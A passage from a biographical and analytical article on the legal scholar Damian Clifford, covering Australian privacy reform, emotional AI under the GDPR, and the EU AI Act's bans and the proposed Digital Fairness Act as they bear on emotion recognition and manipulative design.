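Later research suggests that the difficulty has lasted. In *Two Worlds Apart!*, Bielova, Santos and Gray (2023) still found it "far from straightforward" to turn the legal requirements into an interface. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) describes a shift from crude visual tricks to subtler tactics, including charging people to opt out and making consent hard to withdraw. Withdrawal was the only stage of the process that Gray and colleagues had identified but did not analyse.

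### Consent and contract in Australia

Consent has a smaller formal role in Australian law than in EU law. Under the Privacy Act 1988, an organisation may generally collect ordinary personal information that it reasonably needs for its activities. It needs consent mainly for sensitive information, such as health records, and for some uses that the person would not expect. Most small businesses are exempt from the Act.

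In its 2019 report, the ACCC recommended stronger consent requirements in the Privacy Act and better protection under consumer law. In *Consumer Privacy and Consent* (2020), Clifford and Jeannie Marie Paterson, a law professor at Melbourne, thought such reforms timely. But they warned, in effect, against adopting the European idea of consent in Australia without considering the criticism it has met in Europe. They wanted lawmakers to take account of a long-running debate over how far consent serves consumers' welfare and what other protections it needs.

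Private law, which governs claims between individuals and companies, offers some protections beyond those in privacy statutes. *Data and Private Law* (2023), a collection Clifford edited with Paterson and Kwan Ho Lau, examines what it can contribute. The book's five parts range from theories of what data are to the remedies a person might claim, and it treats private claims as a supplement to regulators' work.

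Clifford and Paterson's own chapter, "Data Rights and Contract Law", covers the rules on whether a contract exists (formation), which terms belong to it (incorporation) and what can undo it (vitiating factors, such as misrepresentation or undue pressure). An online privacy policy raises all three issues. A visitor may never have agreed to the policy, a surprising term may need more notice than a link at the foot of a page, and a misleading description may have led her to sign up. These are general doctrines, unlike the EU directive on unfair terms that Clifford had studied in 2019, and courts in common-law countries can apply them without a new statute. Their practical weakness is the remedy, because a court can cancel a contract and order a refund, but data that a company has already sold or used to train a system is much harder to take back.

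### Machines that sound human

Clifford and Paterson also wrote for the general public. With Richardson and Yvette Maker, also of Melbourne, they asked in *The AI pretenders* (Paterson, Maker and colleagues, 2022) whether companies should make robots and digital assistants seem human. They argued that misleading people in this way treats them as a means to someone else's ends, and that people who trust a device too much may tell it more than they should. A small-print notice that the voice is a machine's will not help much if everything else about the device is lifelike.

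They concluded that less trust might be a good thing, and proposed adding friction. A slightly clunky interface would remind people what they were talking to, and an assistant could use its conversational skill to suggest turning it off during private conversations. They wanted designers to consult users about any such changes.

The article reports early results from a survey of 1,000 Australians, just over half of whom used a digital assistant or smart speaker at least occasionally. Almost a quarter of those users were very or extremely concerned about privacy, and nearly half worried about the device overhearing them, collecting data without their knowledge or storing recordings they could not trace. Most (65.5%) did not know whether they could change the privacy settings, and another 11.1% thought they could not.

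These figures are good evidence that people do not understand the devices they own, but they provide little evidence on whether a human-sounding voice is the cause. According to the article, researchers did not yet know enough about how such voices affect trust. An awkward voice might make people more careful, or it might just annoy them. The survey better supports privacy settings that people can find.

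### Sensitive inferences and a right to be heard

"Artificial Intelligence and Sensitive Inferences" (2022), a chapter by Clifford, Richardson and Normann Witzleb, concerns the protection of sensitive personal data when AI can infer them. Data protection laws usually give extra protection to listed categories such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Such lists work well for medical records but less well for typing speed or sleep patterns, which seem harmless until a company uses them to infer depression. If the law protects only data that are sensitive in themselves, a company can avoid it by inferring what it would otherwise have to ask, but extending protection to any data that could support a sensitive inference would cover almost all data.

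In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of a person's partner can count as sensitive data because it may reveal sexual orientation. Inferences can also be wrong, which was the subject of Clifford's Hong Kong talk. Australian law partly addresses that problem by defining personal information to include opinions about a person "whether true or not". A false guess that someone is depressed is therefore still her personal information. She may not want to have it corrected, though, because she might have to tell the company how she really feels.

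Rights to see or correct data leave each person to deal with a company alone. In "A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making" (2023), Clifford, Richardson, Jake Goldenfein and Aitor Jimenez drew a collective alternative from labour law, where social dialogue means consultation and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives. The article's subtitle, "From Workers' Right to Autonomous Right", signals a move from a right originally held by workers to one that stands apart from employment. In a companion article on contact-tracing technology, Richardson, Clifford and Rachelle Bosua attached such a right to the impact assessment, so that dialogue would be part of judging a technology's risks.

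Existing law contains weaker versions of both ideas. Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. Under the GDPR, a controller carrying out an impact assessment must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives, but only "where appropriate", which the controller initially decides. A right to dialogue would reduce this discretion and address a weakness that Kasirzadeh and Clifford had found in impact assessments, where the company decides what is fair. Representation would be difficult for people who have each been refused a loan by the same algorithm, because they usually don't know one another and so can't easily elect someone to speak for them, as delivery riders can.

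### What Australia enacted

The government responded to the ACCC's report by reviewing the Privacy Act from October 2020. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Act Review Discussion Paper* (2021) summarises 200 submissions. Submitters were generally wary of relying too much on notice and consent. Some proposed a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, and others wanted to prohibit certain practices. This was close to Clifford's own position. In 2023 the department recommended a fair and reasonable test and a tighter definition of consent, and the government agreed to both in principle.

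The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 contains neither. It requires an online privacy code for children, whom Clifford had written about since 2016. From 10 December 2026, it also requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. This is useful to regulators and journalists, but it adds text to documents that few people read and gives people no right to discuss the decision.

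The 2024 Act also allows people to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which fits the argument in *Data and Private Law* for letting individuals supplement the regulator. A claimant must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless, so carelessness alone is not enough. Consumer law has moved further on one of the ACCC's recommendations. Since November 2023, businesses have faced penalties for using unfair terms in standard-form consumer contracts, even if the customer accepted them. These penalties could apply to the worst clauses in a privacy policy if the policy is part of a contract.

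## The book on data protection law and emotion, and the move to LSE, 2023–2026

On 9 February 2023, while still at the ANU, Clifford gave a talk in Hong Kong on how data protection law should understand wrong inferences. According to HKU's notice, he used emotional AI as the case study because its accuracy was already in serious doubt. His thesis had mostly dealt with a different problem, that of companies reading people's moods well enough to exploit them.

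### A wrong label

Suppose a woman who speaks loudly because she is slightly deaf phones her bank, and voice-analysis software records in her file that she is angry. That label is her personal data even though it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments that relate to a person, and the label is such an assessment.

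The GDPR's accuracy principle requires the bank to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Regulators' guidance treats accuracy as a matter of fact. In *Nowak*, however, the Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing, so an exam script full of mistakes is an accurate record of what the candidate knew. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, call these readings absolute and relative accuracy. They adopt relative accuracy because the Court's rulings, unlike the guidance, are binding.

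On that reading, the same label can be accurate enough for one use and not for another. If the bank only uses it to prompt its agent to speak gently, a mistake does the caller little harm. If the bank consults it when she applies for a loan, it has to be much more reliable. Advertising needs very little accuracy because, as Häuselmann and Custers point out, targeting only has to be more accurate than not targeting at all for companies to find it attractive. They also cite a test of eight commercial programs for reading faces, whose accuracy ranged from 48% to 62% and was lower for spontaneous expressions than for posed ones. An advertiser could make money with a program like that, so the accuracy principle probably has the least effect in advertising, the field that worries Clifford most.

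The caller has a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but Häuselmann and Custers doubt that she could use it. They conclude from the case law that she would need objectively verifiable evidence, and only she knows how she felt. She would also have to know about the label, which companies often treat as a trade secret. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had argued that the right does not cover inferences at all, and had proposed a new "right to reasonable inferences". Häuselmann and Custers reject that argument. They also doubt that the new right would solve the problem, because a company could easily claim that its methods were statistically reliable.

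They may be too pessimistic about evidence. In *Deldits* (March 2025), which concerned a refugee's gender in the Hungarian asylum register, the Court held that a person need only produce the evidence that can reasonably be required. For a feeling, that might be the person's own account. Under the GDPR, someone who disputes the accuracy of data can also have its use restricted while the controller checks it, and a bank has no obvious way to check whether a caller was angry during a past call. A regulator could act without any evidence from the caller, since the controller has to prove that it complies with the accuracy principle. Most callers will never find out about the label, which is a harder problem than evidence.

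### Three challenges

In *Data Protection Law and Emotion*, published by Oxford University Press in April 2024, Clifford uses emotional AI to examine the wider question of how much data protection law can achieve when it relies so heavily on individuals. The three central chapters deal in turn with challenges to information categories, individual choice and fairness.

The categories matter because the GDPR covers only personal data and gives extra protection only to a closed list of sensitive kinds, which it calls special categories. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) show in *EU law and emotion data* that emotions fit this scheme badly. Emotions are not on the list, so their protection depends on the kind of data used to detect them. Heart rate and brain activity count as health data, which are on the list. Data about faces and voices generally get no extra protection, because biometric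 data are a special category only when a controller uses them to identify someone uniquely. A company can therefore avoid the stricter rules by inferring a customer's sadness from her face rather than her heart rate.

Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that data about emotions are "never" special data in themselves. That is probably too absolute, because the Court ruled in 2022 that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, and a record of someone's moods could similarly reveal depression. Data about ordinary sadness or irritation would still not be special data.

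The challenge to choice arises because the law relies on people to use consent and their other rights well. Emotional AI makes that harder, since a system that can tell when someone is tired or anxious can pick that moment to ask for her consent.

Fairness is a challenge because the law relies on those who process data to do so fairly. Clifford had been writing about this problem since his 2018 article with Ausloos, and the bank's label is a good example of it. If accuracy depends on purpose, and the bank chooses the purpose, the bank has a lot of influence over how inaccurate its information about customers is allowed to be.

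### The dispute over control

Many scholars think that data protection law should stop relying on control, the idea that people should decide, by consent and by exercising rights, what happens to their data. The first of their two main arguments is that people can't control their data. People deal with too many companies, cannot foresee how a company will combine or reuse their data, and often have no acceptable alternative to agreeing. Better information would not help much, because they lack the time to use it.

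The second argument would hold even if everyone were well informed, because one person's choice affects others. Suppose 10,000 people let an app compare the way they type with how they say they feel. The company can use the results to build a model that guesses anyone's mood from their typing. Each person may have decided sensibly for herself, but none had any reason to consider the people the model would later be used on. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* concludes from collective harms like this that data protection should regulate the infrastructure through which data flow. It also argues that confusing data protection with privacy has limited what data protection can do.

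Clifford accepts much of this. The summary in IViR's *Book talk*, for an October 2024 event in Amsterdam with the scholars Silvia de Conca and Marijn Sax, calls the critics' concerns valid and describes the book as "defending the role of individuals". He replies that the effectiveness of these laws is harder to judge than the critics suggest, and that control has conceptual value regardless of how well it works as a tool. He made the same case at a seminar in Singapore the following month, according to SMU's *Research Seminar by Dr. Damian Clifford* (2024).

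The book's sixth chapter, *The Limits of Data Protection Law* (2024), develops both parts. Clifford distinguishes between the law's limitations as a regulatory instrument and its limits as one framework among many. If a regulator never investigates the bank's anger labels, that is a failure of data protection law, but if the bank charges all its customers too much, the fault may lie with competition law. A critic who blames data protection law for both will underestimate its effectiveness. Clifford, who had worked in both the EU and Australia, also argues that the meaning of control and its relationship to data protection law may vary between jurisdictions, so a criticism that is sound in one country may not apply in another.

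Clifford draws on law and emotion scholarship when discussing the conceptual value of control. This field studies the role of emotions in law and in the decisions that law governs, and one of its main claims is that emotion contributes to good judgement as well as bad. The claim is relevant because the evidence that people manage their data badly often compares them with someone who calmly weighs costs and benefits. A woman who refuses to let her phone track her moods because the idea disgusts her has not done this, but her disgust may accurately reflect her values, and a right to refuse lets her act on it without proving harm. The same scholarship also helps explain why control works badly in practice, since companies can tailor their designs to people's feelings as easily as to facts.

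This is a good answer to anyone who would abolish consent and individual rights because people use them imperfectly, since people also vote imperfectly and that is no reason to abolish voting. It is weaker against the argument about effects on others. The 10,000 app users benefit from deciding for themselves, but that benefit does not justify what their decisions do to everyone else, and only a collective rule can address that. Clifford had proposed such rules himself, including the blacklist in his thesis and the right of social dialogue.

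The difficulty of measuring effectiveness gives no more reason to think that the law works than that it fails. Valuing control for what it expresses is also risky. In his thesis, Clifford objected to a duty to disclose personalised prices because it would make personalised pricing look legitimate. A consent button that almost nobody uses thoughtfully can likewise make tracking look legitimate. His defence of control is most persuasive if the law first removes the worst options and people then choose among the rest.

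### London and the next generation of data rights

Clifford moved to the London School of Economics in September 2025 but kept a link with Australia. The profile *Dr Damian Clifford* from ADM+S, Australia's national research centre on automated decision-making, lists him as an affiliate.

His third book, *Data Rights in Transition* (Bosua, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), had come out online a month earlier. It traces how data rights developed as computers spread after the Second World War. These rights began as practical rules for handling information fairly. The book contrasts them with older human rights, which were utopian and had more symbolic power. It argues that the next generation of data rights should come closer to capturing "the world's imagination" while staying focused on what works.

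The book is 60 pages long, and its four contributors divided the history among them. Megan Richardson wrote about precursors, Rachelle Bosua about the rise of the computer, and Jing Qian and Richardson about the move from policy to activism. According to the table of contents, Clifford's section begins with the loss of control and the rise of control rights, and ends with the social effects of data rights and their possible role in structural change.

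The call for more inspiring rights is slightly at odds with his thesis, in which he warned that new human rights might dilute the existing ones. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to make existing data rights mean more to people, which would fit his defence of control in the 2024 book. But inspiring names can disappoint people who expect more than the law provides. The "right to be forgotten", despite its memorable name, is only a qualified right to have some data erased or some search results removed.

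*Data Rights in Transition* belongs to *Data Rights and Wrongs*, a series of short books that Clifford edits with Jeannie Marie Paterson, his co-editor on *Data and Private Law*. Cambridge University Press lists three themes for the series: reviewing the fundamentals, recalibrating the building blocks, and new approaches. The series welcomes comparative and interdisciplinary work. Richardson and Bosua sit on its editorial board, so three of the book's four authors help run the series.

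Clifford also published a chapter in 2025 with Andrew Ray and Heather Roberts on the constitutional difficulties of combating disinformation in the countries of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Australia and the United Kingdom. In July 2026, his LSE publication list included no work from that year.

### What the AI Act bans

In his thesis, Clifford wanted the EU to blacklist certain commercial uses of emotion detection. Five years later, the EU's AI Act of June 2024 instead banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's recitals justify it by the technology's weak scientific basis and by the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. The first reason applies equally to the technology's use by shops on their customers, whom the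 ban does not protect.

Two more general bans took effect on the same day. They cover AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second doesn't list low mood as a vulnerability, so a shop that used AI to detect a customer's grief and sold them a €40 candle would probably break neither ban.

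The Act allows most other emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Suppliers must manage the risks, document the system and ensure it is accurate enough for its intended purpose, which raises the difficulty with the accuracy principle again. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A simpler duty, to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them, has applied since August 2026.

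All of these emotion recognition rules depend on a narrow definition. The system must use biometric data, so the rules don't cover software that infers someone's mood from the words of her messages. Valk (2026), in *Book Review*, connects this gap with the growing use of AI chatbots, to which people may describe their feelings at length. The data must also be personal, so a screen that adapts to the faces in a crowd without singling anyone out, like the one in Clifford's thesis, could escape the AI Act for the same reason it might escape the GDPR.

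Many commercial uses remain lawful. The table omits the general bans on manipulation and unfair commercial practices, which could still apply in a serious case.

| Use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An employer scores its staff's moods from their faces or voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| A bank's software labels callers angry from their voices | Lawful if the bank has a GDPR ground and tells callers |
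| A street screen adapts its advertisements to the crowd's expressions | Lawful; the duties to inform people and respect objections apply only if it processes personal data |
| A website infers moods from written messages and picks advertisements to match | Lawful with a GDPR ground, normally consent; outside the AI Act's emotion recognition rules |
| A social media platform targets advertisements using heart-rate data | Banned by the Digital Services Act, which forbids platforms to target advertisements by profiling with special categories of data |
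| A shop raises its price for a customer who seems anxious | Lawful if the shop has a GDPR ground and discloses that it has personalised the price automatically |

Much therefore still depends on consent. Vesala, Riekkinen and Rankka (2025), in *Consenting to the Use of Emotional Data by AI-Based Services*, think consent could support various services of this kind, but see practical problems and unresolved legal questions, some of them outside data protection law.

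### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the UCP Directive, the law that Clifford wanted to use. It would re-enact the directive's substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital markets. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the regulation entered into force.

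The proposal would remove some obstacles Clifford had identified. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could add manipulative designs to part of the blacklist without waiting for the legislature. It could also investigate the largest cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If Clifford was right about illegitimate purposes, each new ban would also have an effect under the GDPR, whether or not people had consented.

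The proposal covers two of the three practices he wanted to ban in 2019. It prohibits all traders from using manipulative interfaces and extends to them the Digital Services Act's bans on targeting minors through profiling and on advertising based on special categories of data. But most emotion data are not in a special category, so a trader could still analyse adults' facial expressions and target those who look sad.

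The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising does not include this ban. The ban was the part closest to Clifford's proposal.

A limited ban on personalised pricing prevents traders from using profiling to set prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Oddly, less accurate emotional AI would give a trader a stronger defence, because a shop whose software is right about half the time could argue that it was never reasonably certain that anyone was distressed.

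Early reactions were mixed. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, found significant advances but questioned the proposal's scope and coherence. Anne-Lise Sibony wrote a 2020 chapter with Clifford on unlawful personalisation in EU consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomed the new prohibitions but thought the proposal still left too much to users. She works for European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns for stricter rules. The German journalist Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, was harsher, calling it a slacker of a law that treats personalised advertising too gently. The omission from the impact assessment supports the critics on emotional advertising.

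In November 2025 the Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that could have the opposite effect and would help the operator of a street screen. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.

### Protecting the category instead

Elisabeth Steindl, an Austrian legal scholar, has examined the same body of law but proposes a different remedy. Her book *A Datafied Mind* (2025) covers both emotion technology and neurotechnology, which records or influences activity in the nervous system. In her own summary, *When Minds Are Turned Into Data* (2026), she treats the AI Act as a baseline that needs further sector-specific rules, including some bans. Like Clifford, she prefers ordinary legislation to new fundamental rights.

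Her main proposal is to add "mind data" to the GDPR's special categories. Valk reports that the term would cover personal data produced by automated processing that aims to identify or infer a person's emotions, thoughts, intentions or psychological state. The source of the data would no longer matter, so a mood inferred from a text message would have the same protection as one inferred from a pulse. Valk finds the proposal persuasive but wonders whether the Court of Justice could achieve the same result by interpreting existing law.

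Mind data would also fit well with the Digital Fairness Act. The proposed advertising ban refers to the GDPR's special categories, so adding mind data to them would extend the ban to emotional targeting. Consumer law would then rely on a data protection category to determine which advertisements are illegal. Clifford wanted to connect the two fields in the other direction, using consumer law to determine which purposes are illegitimate under data protection law.

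The drawback of Steindl's definition is that it includes "intentions", so it could cover much of ordinary targeted advertising. For example, an ad network infers an intention when it concludes that a visitor who read three articles about running plans to buy shoes. Clifford's approach of banning particular uses avoids this problem, but it requires someone to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation. Steindl's category is easier to write into law, which is also why the advertising industry would probably resist it more.
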